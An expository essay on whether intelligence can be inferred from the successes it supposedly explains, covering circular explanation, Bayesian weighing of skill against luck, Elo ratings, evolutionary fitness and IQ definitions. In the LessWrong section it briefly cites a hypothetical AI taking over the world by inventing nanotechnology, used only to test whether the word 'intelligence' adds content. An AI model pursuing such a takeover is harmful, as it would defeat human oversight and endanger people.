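# Whether intelligence can be inferred from the outcomes it is said to cause

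## What is the circle from outcome to intelligence and back?

People often explain success by intelligence and also judge intelligence by success. A general wins a string of battles, and his admirers say he won because he is a genius. When asked how they know he is a genius, they point to the battles. People make the same two claims about chess players, fund managers and artificial intelligence (AI). They say a program passed a hard exam because it is intelligent, and that the pass shows how intelligent it is.

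Much sound reasoning looks as circular as these two claims do. For example, a doctor can reasonably infer an infection from a fever and then say that the infection caused the fever. Philosophers call such an explanation self-evidencing, because its main evidence is the event it explains. Judging the two claims therefore requires looking at what the admirers mean by "genius" and what else could have won the battles.

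### The argument in steps

Admirers rarely stop at praise. They want the general to command the next campaign too. Written out for any system, human or machine, their reasoning runs like this:

1. The system achieved O.
2. So the system is intelligent.
3. The system achieved O because it is intelligent.
4. So the system will achieve P.

O is a result already on record, such as the victories, and P is a result nobody has seen yet, such as victory in the next war.

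Somebody chose which fact to report in step 1. In a country with forty generals, one has the best record even if none has talent, and he is the one people talk about.

Step 2 goes wrong when a rival cause was present, meaning something other than the claimed ability that could have produced the same result. The general may have had twice as many men, or the enemy commander may have been ill. An AI model's training data may have included the examination answers.

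The trouble with step 3 is harder to see. If "intelligent" in step 2 meant only "the sort of thing that achieves O", then step 3 amounts to "it achieved O because it is the sort of thing that achieves O". People also double count the evidence by treating step 3 as a new discovery. The victories were already used in step 2 to infer genius, but people feel that genius explains them so well that the fit is one more reason to believe in it.

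The argument depends most on step 4, which has the least support, since P may require skills that O didn't test. Bruiger (2021) also points out in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that many definitions leave it unclear whether intelligence means observed behaviour or an inner capacity. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) If it means observed behaviour, step 2 needs almost no argument, since the behaviour is visible, but nothing follows about P. If it means an inner capacity, something may follow about P, but step 2 needs a real argument. Switching from the first meaning to the second after step 2 leaves the forecast about P unsupported.

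### Four terms and three circles

An *outcome* is a result, such as a won battle, a solved test item, or a forecast that came true. A *performance* is what a system did on a given occasion under given conditions. A general's performance in a battle is the set of orders he gave to that army on that ground, and it can be excellent even if he loses. A *capability* is what a system would do across a stated range of conditions if given the task. A *disposition* is a property defined by how a thing would behave under certain conditions. Fragility is a disposition, because a wine glass sitting untouched in the cupboard is fragile if it would break when struck.

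Capability is a disposition in this sense, so it has to be inferred. Onlookers see outcomes and sometimes the performance, but they can't see what the general would have done with half the army. Intelligence, on most definitions, is a very broad capability, so inferring it goes even further beyond the evidence.

The complaint that an argument is circular can mean at least three things, and they call for different repairs.

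In *definitional circularity*, the speaker defines the cause as whatever produces the outcome, as in "Genius is whatever wins battles, and his genius won this one." This explanation is flawed because it cannot be false.

An argument has *evidential circularity* when the evidence offered for its conclusion already assumes that conclusion. For example, someone might say, "The retreat was a masterstroke, because a genius ordered it, and only a genius could retreat like that." A listener who doubts that the commander is a genius will see an ordinary retreat, which is no evidence of genius.

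*Explanatory circularity* occurs when a speaker explains one thing by another, then explains the second by the first. An example is "They won because their morale was high, and their morale was high because they won." This is circular only if both halves refer to the same battle. If last month's victory raised morale and that morale helped them win this month, the explanation is an ordinary causal chain with a feedback loop.

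The admirers' two claims need not involve any of these faults. In "he is a genius because he won", "because" introduces a reason to believe that he is a genius, while in "he won because he is a genius", it introduces the cause of his win. An effect can be evidence of its cause, so the two claims are consistent.

### Opium and its dormitive virtue

The standard example of an empty explanation comes from a mock medical examination in the last scene of Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). The examiners ask the candidate why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it contains a dormitive virtue, a power to cause sleep, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the chorus admits him to the profession. Bruiger applied the joke to intelligence, arguing that it is tempting but circular to turn observed behaviour into a property and then hold the property responsible for the behaviour.

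Philosophers of Molière's time criticized real explanations of this kind, and Taylor collects several of their complaints in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*. Joseph Glanvill called the claim that fire burns by virtue of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke thought that talk of faculties came down to saying that something able to digest does the digesting. Nicolas Malebranche objected that philosophers gave fire a separate faculty for each effect they noticed, such as drying or hardening. It is easy to do the same with generals, crediting one with a gift for sieges after a successful siege and a gift for retreats after a successful retreat.

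Together, the objections form a dilemma. If the dormitive virtue is only the fact that opium regularly puts people to sleep, the candidate has explained a fact by itself. If it is something further, hidden in the opium, that produces the regularity, his answer is no longer circular, but he has posited a mysterious entity without saying what it is. A separate complaint is that the answer leaves out the mechanism. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which bind to receptors in the brain, and an examiner could fairly expect an explanation of that kind.

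Still, some philosophers deny that the answer is wholly empty. The best-known defence is David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986), which holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, however little. Lewis's test for whether a statement gives any such information is whether it excludes some story about how the event came about. In his example, merchants know that opium is inert but want to sell it as a sleeping drug, so they secretly give a real sedative to every patient who takes it. A doctor who says that opium has a dormitive virtue implies that this story is false and that something in the opium was involved in causing the sleep.

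"He won because he is a genius" tells us little about why he won. Lewis noted that one way an explanation can disappoint is by being true but weak, because it excludes few of the possible causal histories. Since this weakness is a matter of degree, it is better to ask how many other stories the genius explanation excludes than whether it explains the win at all.

It also matters what one is trying to explain. Taylor observes that most controversy is about the general claim that opium *reliably* induces sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. It is easier to accept that "Laura fell asleep because she ingested opium, which has a dormitive virtue", or that this is why she fell asleep before Sarah, who took none. The same holds for the military general. "He regularly wins because he has a talent for winning" is close to the circular explanation Molière mocked, but a listener learns something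 about a particular battle from "He won at the river because of his own talent, and not because the enemy's powder was wet".

Even the general claim has modern defenders of a sort. Some metaphysicians hold that the basic properties of matter are dispositions. In Taylor's example, Alexander Bird says there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium because uranium is disposed to chain-react and explode before it reaches that weight. His explanation has much the same form as the candidate's answer. Taylor thinks an explanation must report something the fact really depends on and must also suit the occasion. She leaves open whether the dormitive virtue meets the first condition. Even if it does, it may be the wrong kind of answer for a medical examination, where people want a mechanism.

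A further difficulty is whether a disposition can cause anything. Lewis imagined two men who are immune to smallpox, Walt because he carries antibodies and Milt because he carries dormant antibody-makers. If immunity is whatever protects a man, it keeps both men healthy, but it is a different property in each. If immunity is the bare fact of having some protective property, the two men share it, but on Lewis's view that fact causes nothing, because the protection comes entirely from the antibodies. He saw no need to choose between these two meanings. Similarly, if one general wins by reading his opponents and another by never losing track of his supplies, "genius" is either one name for two causes or a shared description that causes nothing by itself. The word can still direct attention to a real cause in each man, but it doesn't establish that the cause is the same in both, or that both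 will do well in the same next war.

### Weighing one cause against another

If the worth of "he won because he is a genius" depends on the stories it competes with, it helps to have a rule for the competition. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has a form made for comparing two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Call the hypothesis of ability H, a rival such as luck R, and the victory E. The rule then reads:

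$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

The prior odds are the probability of H divided by the probability of R, both judged before the battle. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the victory if H is true divided by its probability if R is true. A ratio above 1 shifts the odds towards ability, one below 1 shifts them towards the rival explanation, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. The rule still applies when H is the cause of E, so inferring genius from victory is legitimate in principle.

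The faults described earlier are misuses of this ratio. If someone defines "able" as "victorious", P(E | H) is 1 only because of that definition. Someone who counts the same evidence twice multiplies by the same ratio twice. The ratio always compares a hypothesis with a particular rival. A victory may be strong evidence against luck but hardly any evidence against a two-to-one advantage in men, since an army that size would probably have won under any commander.

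### The quarrel over General Lee

In 2012 members of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, argued over almost exactly this case. A member called XiXiDu had posted *The Futility of Intelligence*, a close adaptation of *The Futility of Emergence*, a 2007 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had complained that people offer "emergence" as an explanation when it predicts nothing, and XiXiDu made the same complaint about "intelligence". He objected to using the word alone as an explanation, because someone who learns that an AI's advantage is "intelligence" can make no new prediction about what it will do. He had no objection to saying that a machine computes a particular algorithm, provided the speaker specifies the algorithm.

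He proposed deleting the word "intelligence" from a sentence that uses it to explain something, then checking whether the sentence has lost anything. One of his examples was the claim that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. With the deletion, the claim becomes that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology, which seems to be the same forecast. In a companion exercise, he replaced "intelligence" with "magic" and asked whether the reader knew any less.

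Another member, Yvain, answered that it is informative to say a cheetah won a race because it is fast, since it might instead have won through a head start or because the other animals were not trying. In the same way, he argued, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out overwhelming numbers, luck and superior technology as the explanation. (Robert E. Lee commanded the main Confederate army in the American Civil War.) Yvain granted that one could go deeper, into the cheetah's muscles or Lee's brain, but he did not think every explanation had to start at the most basic level, just as nobody explains the First World War by starting with the electrons in the assassin's head.

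This is Lewis's test applied to a military example, and it exposes a weakness in the deletion exercise. If we delete the explanation from Yvain's sentence, we are left with "General Lee won his battles", which gives no cause and rules out no rival explanation. The nanotechnology sentence survives deletion largely because it already names the means. Another commenter made this point by changing the example to an AI that takes over the world by doing something no human could foresee. Countless things are unforeseeable, but very few of them lead to world domination, so we need a word for whatever picks out those few. The exercise is a fair way to find a word that adds nothing to a particular sentence, but it does not show that the word adds nothing in every sentence.

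A different reply to Yvain went deeper. The commenter could see how to put numbers or weapons into a simulation of a battle and work out what victory they would predict, but could think of hardly any way to measure tactical ability except to pit generals against each other repeatedly and see who won, much as chess and go players get their ratings. If that is the only measure, "intelligent" excludes luck in name only, and the reasoning is circular again. The commenter drew a parallel with investment companies, which launch many funds, quietly close the poor ones and print the survivors' results in the brochure. The commenter then asked how anyone could tell whether a general who had won several seemingly even battles in a row would be skilled or merely lucky. Part of Yvain's answer was to consider evidence from outside the battlefield, such as the general's grades at West Point or whether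 other generals thought his tactics brilliant. That is the right sort of answer because grades are measured separately from victories, though they are weaker evidence about war than war itself.

The two also disagreed about step 4, the move from one success to another. Yvain thought the case for a general ability was plain when the differences in ability were large enough. A dog would be a terrible general, even with instruction, and a terrible mathematician and chess player too. His opponent suspected that skill in war and skill at chess have little in common, and added that some tasks have a ceiling. Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so if the full solution were available online, an ordinary person who looked it up could draw with any superintelligence. The draw would result from the rules of checkers and could not distinguish a great mind from a competent one.

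In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, XiXiDu conceded that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, as "technology" does, but complained that the concept is too vague for anyone to estimate how probable an AI's advantage is, or how large. He compared it to the word "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts. According to the former staff writer Ron Moore, the writers typed it wherever the plot needed rescuing and left consultants to fill in the jargon. One commenter thought the comparison unfair and likened an imprecise claim to answering "Where are my keys?" with "Your keys exist!", which is useless to someone in a hurry but does rule out that the keys have been destroyed. XiXiDu's narrower complaint still holds, because someone who knows that Lee won by intelligence and not by numbers still cannot say how large an army he could have beaten.

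## When is it sound to infer a cause from the outcome it explains?

The quarrel over General Lee did not settle whether his admirers may infer his talent from his victories when they have little other evidence. Scientists often make such inferences. An astronomer sees dark lines in a star's spectrum and concludes that the star's atmosphere contains hydrogen, helium and calcium, because atoms of those elements absorb light at exactly the missing wavelengths. The lines may be the only evidence of the elements that explain them.

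### Explanations that rest on what they explain

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term "self-evidencing" for cases in which the event being explained is the only evidence for some part of its explanation, or an essential part of the only evidence. In one of his examples, soap bubbles grow out from under a hot, freshly washed tumbler placed upside down on a wet plate, because the glass warms the air trapped inside and the air pushes out a film of soap between the rim and the plate. The bubbles are practically the only evidence that the film was there.

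Hempel's defence depends on what a person is using the explanation for. If someone doubted that the star's spectrum had dark lines at all, it would be circular to answer that it must have them because of the hydrogen, when the only reason to believe in the hydrogen is the lines. But anyone who asks *why* the lines are there already accepts that they are there. Nor does the event explain itself, since "the spectrum has dark lines" is not one of the statements doing the explaining. It is a reason to believe one of them. The same defence covers the general's admirers, since nobody cites his genius to prove that he won. (Wilhelm (2024), in *Explanatory Circles*, argues that facts sometimes really do explain one another, as in feedback loops, but Hempel's defence doesn't need that.)

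As Hempel granted, an explanation can be poorly supported even if it isn't circular. The astronomer's inference is well supported because established optics implies that those spectral lines appear only if those elements are present, whereas no equally well-established theory implies that only geniuses win battles.

Hempel also discussed a trait that nobody could detect except through its outcome. Strong ultraviolet radiation gives some people skin cancer, but many others exposed to it never develop the disease, so the dose alone cannot explain why one patient did. Hempel proposed that some people have a disposition, radiation sensitivity, which means that they will develop skin cancer if they receive intense radiation. If a patient develops the cancer after such radiation, that is evidence that he was sensitive, and his sensitivity together with the radiation explains the cancer.

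Explaining a patient's cancer by the patient's sensitivity sounds a lot like explaining opium's effect by its dormitive virtue. Hempel accepted the explanation anyway, because someone might find a separate test for sensitivity, and a doctor could then use the same explanation to predict the cancer before it appeared. He held that an explanation of an event is adequate only if anyone who had known the explanatory facts in time would have had good reason to expect the event.

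The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that some good explanations fail this requirement. When a man murders his wife out of jealousy, we learn only from the murder that his jealousy was strong enough to make him kill. Hempel replied that this shows only that people did not know it beforehand, not that they could not have known it. The reply is fair, but it makes the requirement easy to meet, because anyone who credits a general with talent can add that a test for talent may be found one day.

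Peter Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, thought that inferring a cause from the outcome it explains was common throughout science. A star's motion away from the earth explains the red-shift of its light (its shift towards longer wavelengths), and the red-shift may be an essential part of an astronomer's evidence for that motion. Lipton called this circularity curious but benign. On the model he described, an observation supports a hypothesis precisely because the hypothesis would explain it. Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, calls the pattern an explanatory-evidentiary circle and gives the example of a footprint in the snow outside a window.

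Under Lipton's full formula, we should infer the best of the available competing explanations, and only when it is good enough. He also thought that many requests for an explanation ask why one thing happened rather than another. A good answer names a cause that made the difference. For example, untreated syphilis can lead to paresis, a form of partial paralysis. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not have syphilis, the disease explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. It doesn't explain why Smith rather than Doe developed it if Doe also had untreated syphilis.

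Ignaz Semmelweis used such contrasts in the nineteenth century to find the cause of childbed fever, which was killing women who gave birth in his hospital. Almost all the cases were in one of its two maternity wards, so he could rule out any cause that affected both wards equally. Medical students examined women only in that ward, and they came there straight from performing autopsies, so he concluded that they were infecting the women. He then had the students disinfect their hands, which let him also compare the ward before and after the change. The general's admirers need a similar comparison, such as how the same army performed under a different commander.

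Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", meaning the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. His example of an explanation that is very likely but not at all lovely was that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". He argued that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, but he admitted that a critic could say they are actually relying on something else, such as the ordinary rules of probability.

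### Circular arguments and degrees of belief

In *The problem of circularity in evidence, argument, and explanation*, the psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2011) examined a series of complaints that psychological research was full of circular arguments and explanations, and asked whether circularity was the underlying problem in each case. One of her topics was circular analysis, which is easiest to see in brain imaging. A researcher scans volunteers while they look at faces, picks out the spots in the brain that responded most strongly, and then uses the same scans to report how strongly those spots respond. Chance helped some of the spots to stand out, so the reported figure will tend to be too high. "Circular" is a fair name for this, but the specific fault is that the researcher has used the same random noise twice, once to choose the spots and once to measure them. Measuring the chosen spots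 in a fresh set of scans removes the fault.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how bad a circular argument is. Hahn, Oaksford and Corner (2005), in *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength*, used it to work out when circular reasoning is good and when it is bad. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, explain the idea more fully and judge an argument partly by how far it changes a listener's degree of belief. "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid, since the conclusion follows from the premise. But a listener who gives the conclusion a 30% chance must also give the premise 30%, so the argument leaves his belief unchanged and is as weak as an argument can be.

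An argument that looks circular can still change beliefs. Scientists often need a theory to interpret the observations they offer in support of it. Those observations can still count for or against the theory because people hold theories with varying confidence. Someone who is half convinced can interpret the observations provisionally and come away either more convinced or less. This would not work if people could only accept or reject a theory outright, because only those who already accepted it could use the observations, and they would not need them. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) point out in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* that many widely accepted arguments have the same structure as the textbook examples of circular argument. They conclude that the problem with the textbook examples is their content, not their form.

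The same test works on the admirer who called a retreat a masterstroke because a genius had ordered it. His argument is circular, so it gives a doubter no reason to change his mind. But he could instead point to records showing that the army slipped away at night without losing a gun. That argument would not be circular, because a doubter can check the records without assuming that the commander was skilled, but it would be weak. If skilled commanders manage such an escape in 60% of their retreats and ordinary ones in 20%, the likelihood ratio is 3. Someone who had thought there was a 1% chance that the commander was skilled should now think there is about a 3% chance.

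Hahn and Oaksford accept that this makes the strength of an argument depend on who is listening, and they think it should. Two listeners with very different starting beliefs can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and enough evidence will bring them together unless one of them started at 0% or 100%, because no evidence can change those beliefs. An admirer who is 100% sure of the general's genius will be just as sure after a string of defeats, so the victories were never his reason for believing in it.

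### Four even battles

A commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence* asked how to tell skill from luck when a general wins four seemingly even battles in a row, concludes that he must be a genius and suggests that people make him president. The commenter pointed out that one in sixteen equally competent generals would have the same record, since the chance of winning four even battles by luck is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½. Yvain replied that, if skill and luck were equally probable beforehand, there was now a 93% chance that the general was skilled rather than lucky.

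Yvain seems to have subtracted one-sixteenth from one. But one-sixteenth is the probability that a merely lucky general wins four times, and Yvain wanted the probability that a general who has won four times is merely lucky. To calculate that, we also need to know how often a skilled general would win four times. If a skilled general always wins, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/16, or 16. With equal priors, the odds are then 16 to 1 in favour of skill, a probability of about 94%.

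The assumptions matter far more than the slip. Few people would say that half of all generals are geniuses, and even great generals sometimes lose. The commenter who invented the general asked what genius was supposed to be and how many generals had it. Perhaps none did, since someone would win each battle even without it.

More cautious assumptions give a very different answer. Let one general in a hundred be skilled, and let a skilled general win 80% of even battles. The likelihood ratio is then:

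$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)} = \frac{0.8^4}{0.5^4} = \frac{0.4096}{0.0625} \approx 6.55$$

The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 6.55 to 99, which is a probability of 6.2%. The four wins have made skill about six times as probable as it was, and it is still improbable. The forecast has barely changed:

$$P(\text{fifth win}) = 0.062 \times 0.8 + 0.938 \times 0.5 \approx 0.52$$

The same calculation would have put the general's chance of winning his first battle at 50.3%, so four straight victories have raised his chance of winning the next one by less than two percentage points.

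Someone who began at 50% would now be at 87%. He and the sceptic disagree about the general but agree that the four wins multiply the odds by 6.55, which is the kind of agreement Hahn and Oaksford had in mind. Further battles would settle their disagreement. Each win multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so a sceptic who began at 1% would pass 50% after ten straight wins. Each defeat multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so any battle could count against the hypothesis of skill, and one defeat cancels about two wins.

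Counting the same evidence more than once removes the risk. An admirer who has correctly arrived at 6.2% might notice how well genius would explain those four wins and multiply the odds by 6.55 again. He might then read a glowing biography based on the same battles and multiply the odds a third time.

| Times he counts the four wins | Probability of skill | Forecast of a fifth win |
|---|---|---|
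| Once | 6.2% | 52% |
| Twice | 30% | 59% |
| Three times | 74% | 72% |

The general has fought no more battles, and would have needed twelve straight wins to justify that 74%. People rarely count the same evidence more than once when they work with pencil and paper, but it is easy to do by accident. Someone reads a newspaper report of the battles, then an essay by a historian who relied on the report, then hears a friend who has read the essay praise the general, and feels that three sources agree.

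Even a correct calculation compares skill only with luck. Suppose the general has ordinary talent but has a spy in the enemy's headquarters, and that this is enough to win 80% of even battles. Four wins are then as likely with the spy as with skill, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, and it would still be 1 after forty wins. To tell them apart, we would have to see how the general does after the enemy catches the spy.

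### Circles with one solution

In *Circularity*, the philosopher John Norton (2020) argues that a critic who finds a circle in an argument must go on to show what harm it does. He complains that people treat finding the circle as settling the matter. He thinks the harm depends on whether the claims in the circle contradict one another, leave the answer open, or fix a single answer.

He calls a circle "vicious" only if it produces a contradiction. "I am lying" is vicious because if it is true it is false, and if it is false it is true.

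Some circular inferences are consistent but leave the answer open. John Dalton's early atomic theory had this problem. He needed the formulas of compounds to work out the relative weights of atoms, but he needed the weights to work out the formulas. His evidence allowed water to be H₂O, HO or HO₂, among other formulas, and he chose HO. Chemists took more than half a century to gather the evidence that established H₂O. Norton puts begging the question in the same class because it also fails to settle its conclusion. It is objectionable because it is presented as if it had settled it.

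Harmless circular definitions have a definite solution. For example, the black area of a yin-yang symbol equals the white area, and the white area is whatever the black leaves over. Although each area is defined by the other, the only solution is that each is half of the symbol.

Research can turn a bad circle into a harmless one, as it did with radiocarbon dating. Living things contain carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, half of which decays every 5,730 years. A laboratory can date an object from how much is left if it knows how much there was at the start. Researchers first assumed that ancient levels matched modern ones, but the resulting dates conflicted with historians' dates. So they used objects of known age to work out the ancient levels and draw up a calibration curve. After that, Norton says, each kind of dating could check the other. Under the rule against double counting,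 an object that helped to fix the curve can't also count as new confirmation of it, but a newly excavated one can.

Chess ratings form a circle of the same sort, and they help with the worry, from the argument over General Lee, that an ability measured only by results is just another word for winning. The Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number that depends only on results. A win against a strong opponent raises a player's rating more than a win against a weak one. But the opponent's rating also depends on results, perhaps including earlier games against the same player. The system turns a difference in ratings into a forecast:

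$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Suppose A leads B by 200 points, B leads C by 200, and A and C have never met. The formula gives A an expected score of 0.76 against B, and B the same against C. A's rating is 400 points above C's, so A's expected score against C is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91.

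The formula gives that figure by multiplying ratios. A 200-point rating lead means a player should score about 3.16 points for every point the opponent scores. Two such steps give a ratio of 3.16 × 3.16, or 10 to 1, so the stronger player should score 0.91 of the points.

That forecast could be wrong. A's style might work well against B's, B's against C's, and C's against A's, as in rock-paper-scissors. No set of ratings could then fit the results, and it would be a mistake to rank these players by a single strength. A hundred players can form 4,950 pairs, but once we fix one player's rating, we have only 99 other ratings to adjust to fit the results of all those pairs, so a good fit isn't guaranteed by definition.

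A trait we know only from results can still be informative if it helps us predict results we did not use to measure it. If A has a higher rating than B only because he beat B, the rating does little to explain that win, but it is much more useful for predicting how A will do against C.

Elo ratings are also partly conventional. Adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no forecast, because the formula uses only differences. You can't tell from ratings which of two chess clubs is stronger until members of one have played members of the other. Generals are harder to rate than chess players because they fight few battles, seldom on equal terms, and often against opponents with hardly any other record.

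### Predicting the win without the moves

A belief in someone's ability can have content even if it doesn't help us predict what he will do next. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart by their moves. To predict either man's move, he could only look for the best move he can find, so his guess in any given position would be the same for both. But his belief that Kasparov is the better player does predict that the game will probably end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov. A loss or a draw for Kasparov would be evidence against that belief.

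His other example is a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't guess whether his friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. He would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to make completely different turns. To make this prediction, he needs to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the roads.

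Predicting the outcome of a process without being able to predict its steps seems less remarkable than Yudkowsky found it, because we can do the same with a fair coin, which has no intelligence. Nobody can predict a single toss, but in a thousand tosses the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time.

The objection defeats any definition of intelligence as unpredictable steps with a predictable result, but the coin's and Kasparov's results are predictable for different reasons. Nearly all possible sequences of a thousand tosses contain roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, so we should expect about 500 heads if nothing is steering the tosses. Kasparov would almost certainly lose to a grandmaster if he picked his moves at random, so his win is predictable only because he chooses them some other way.

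The difference also shows when something interferes. If a prankster replaces the first hundred tosses with heads, the remaining tosses are unaffected, so the expected number of heads rises from 500 to 550. If roadworks close the friend's usual route, he takes another one and the passenger still catches the flight. An observer could therefore tell the driver from the coin by disturbing each and seeing whether the result stays the same.

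Something can pass even that test without being intelligent in the everyday sense. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever someone drops it, and returns there after a push. Yudkowsky thought "intelligence" was too narrow a word for the general phenomenon. He preferred "optimization process", which he also applied to natural selection, where nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism.

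## Is the explanation empty if intelligence is defined as success?

Critics have called Darwin's theory empty for the same reason that XiXiDu thought "intelligence" was empty. If "the fittest" just means the organisms that survive, then the biologists' claim that the fittest survive means only that survivors survive, and no experiment could count against it. Psychologists who explain test scores by intelligence and management researchers who explain profits by valuable resources have also been accused of defining their terms circularly.

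Bruiger comes close to conceding that the explanation is empty. He thinks a reasonable definition of intelligence must rest on biology, where intelligence is the ability to survive, and he grants that all living things are then "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent". If every living beetle is intelligent, intelligence can't explain why one beetle outlived another.

### Fitness and the unlucky twin

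In *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979), the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty replied that fitness is a propensity to survive and reproduce, which is different from actually doing so. A propensity is a disposition to produce an outcome with a certain probability. A fair coin has a propensity of ½ to land heads, even when it lands tails. Mills and Beatty measured an organism's fitness by its expected number of offspring in a given environment, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. An insect with an even chance of leaving six offspring or none has a fitness of 3, although it will never leave three.

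Their test case came from Scriven, the philosopher who had challenged Hempel with the jealous husband. Identical twins are together in a forest when lightning kills one of them. The other later has offspring. If fitness means the number of offspring, the survivor was fitter, but nothing about the survivor's body or habits accounts for the difference. On the propensity view, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. The claim that the survivor was fitter is then false, so it can't be true by definition.

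Even on this reply, "fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring" follows almost directly from the definition of fitness. More specific claims could be false, such as the claim that dark moths are fitter than pale ones in a sooty wood. In the 1950s the biologist Bernard Kettlewell released marked peppered moths of both colours in a polluted wood near Birmingham, and he later recaptured about twice as large a share of the dark moths as of the pale ones. In an unpolluted wood in Dorset, the pale moths did better by about the same factor. Birds were eating the moths that stood out against the bark. Anyone who knew that could have predicted both results from the colour of the trees, before counting the survivors.

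One objection to the propensity reply, in *Fitness as a Function*, is that sugar's propensity to dissolve does little to explain why it dissolves, and can only suggest where to look for the real explanation. Fitness is then like opium's dormitive virtue, and Lewis's defence of that virtue applies to fitness too. Saying that the dark moths did better because they were fitter rules out mere luck, but a fuller explanation has to mention the birds that ate the moths.

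*Fitness and the Twins* (Sober 2020) argues that evolutionary theory does not settle whether the twins were equally fit, because it is fundamentally about the fitness of traits rather than of individual organisms. Claims about traits are also easier to check. Luck mostly averages out across thousands of moths that share a colour, but each twin has only one life. The general's admirers face the same difficulty as someone judging a twin's fitness, because they are trying to infer a single individual's propensity to succeed.

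### "What the tests test"

Psychology got its own version of the slogan in 1923. The US Army had tested its recruits during the First World War, and the public was alarmed to hear that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Edwin Boring answered in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that people had misunderstood what the army was measuring. "Intelligence is what the tests test", he wrote, and psychologists have quoted the line against him ever since. *Human Abilities*, by the psychologist Robert Sternberg and a colleague, calls the definition "empty and circular".

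The explanation is only partly empty. Just before his famous line, Boring defined intelligence as the *capacity* to do well in an intelligence test, so an intelligent person can still do badly on a given day. He also began from observations that could have turned out otherwise. People who take a test twice get similar scores, and different tests rank them in roughly the same order. Calling someone intelligent therefore tells us little about why they did well on the test already taken, but it does predict how they will do on another test, and that prediction might fail. Boring meant the definition to last only until research allowed psychologists to extend it.

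He also acknowledged how narrow it was. Some competent army surgeons had scored low. Most of the tests were timed, so he compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. On this view, a surgeon with less of it had learned more slowly and gained his skill relatively late.

With this comparison, though, Boring had moved from test performance to something inside the person that drives many performances. His reason was that scores on different tests correlate. If some ability had a 60 per cent correlation with test scores, he would call it 60 per cent intelligence and 40 per cent special ability. (Statisticians would square the correlation and say that the two measures share 36 per cent of their variance.)

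Others tried to repair the definition. Humphreys (1994), in *Intelligence From the Standpoint of a (Pragmatic) Behaviorist*, defined intelligence as the size of a person's intellectual repertoire and let a consensus of researchers decide what counts as intellectual. Flynn (1994), in *Giving g a Fair Chance*, thought this was still circular, but also thought the theory deserved to prevail, at least for a while, if it produced better predictors of achievement at school and work. That seems right, because a theory with a bad definition can still make accurate predictions. A short comment, *Intelligence* (2014), traces the trouble to a confusion between the definition researchers need before they have a theory and the one they can give afterwards. Boring's definition was the first kind, since he offered it as a starting point.

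### Howe's complaint

The British psychologist Michael Howe argued in *Intelligence as an Explanation* (1988) that the word "intelligence" describes how well people perform without explaining why. Ten years later, *Can IQ change?* contrasted intelligence as an abstract noun for the state of being intelligent with intelligence as an inner quality that *causes* people to be intelligent. Howe thought that claims about how fixed IQ is had given the causal idea credibility it didn't deserve.

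Howe's evidence was that IQ changes a good deal. Adopted children can average around 20 points more than their biological parents and siblings. Defenders of a fixed IQ replied that gains from programmes such as Head Start, which offers early education to poor American children, were often small and tended to fade. Howe answered that most of the early programmes had lasted no more than two months, or around 180 hours, while a committed young musician needs about 3,000 hours to reach the top grade of the British music examinations. Most new skills also fade if people have no chance to use them. IQ scores usually stay much the same from year to year, but this doesn't show that they can't be changed, any more than it does for telephone numbers.

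This is a good case against a fixed IQ, but it doesn't show that intelligence causes nothing. Muscular strength grows with training and fades without it, yet it still explains why one person can lift a piano and another can't. To refute the causal claim, Howe needed to show that no single thing affects test scores the way muscle affects lifting.

Sternberg's *Explaining Away Intelligence* (1988) replied to Howe's paper of the same year, and Ted Nettelbeck's *Intelligence Does Exist* (1990) answered a later article by Howe. Each man's research suggested how intelligence could become more than a description. Sternberg had timed people solving analogies and split the work into steps, such as inferring how the first two terms are related and applying that relation to the third. Nettelbeck studied inspection time, the shortest glimpse a person needs to judge reliably which of two lines is longer.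 People who need less time tend to score higher on IQ tests.

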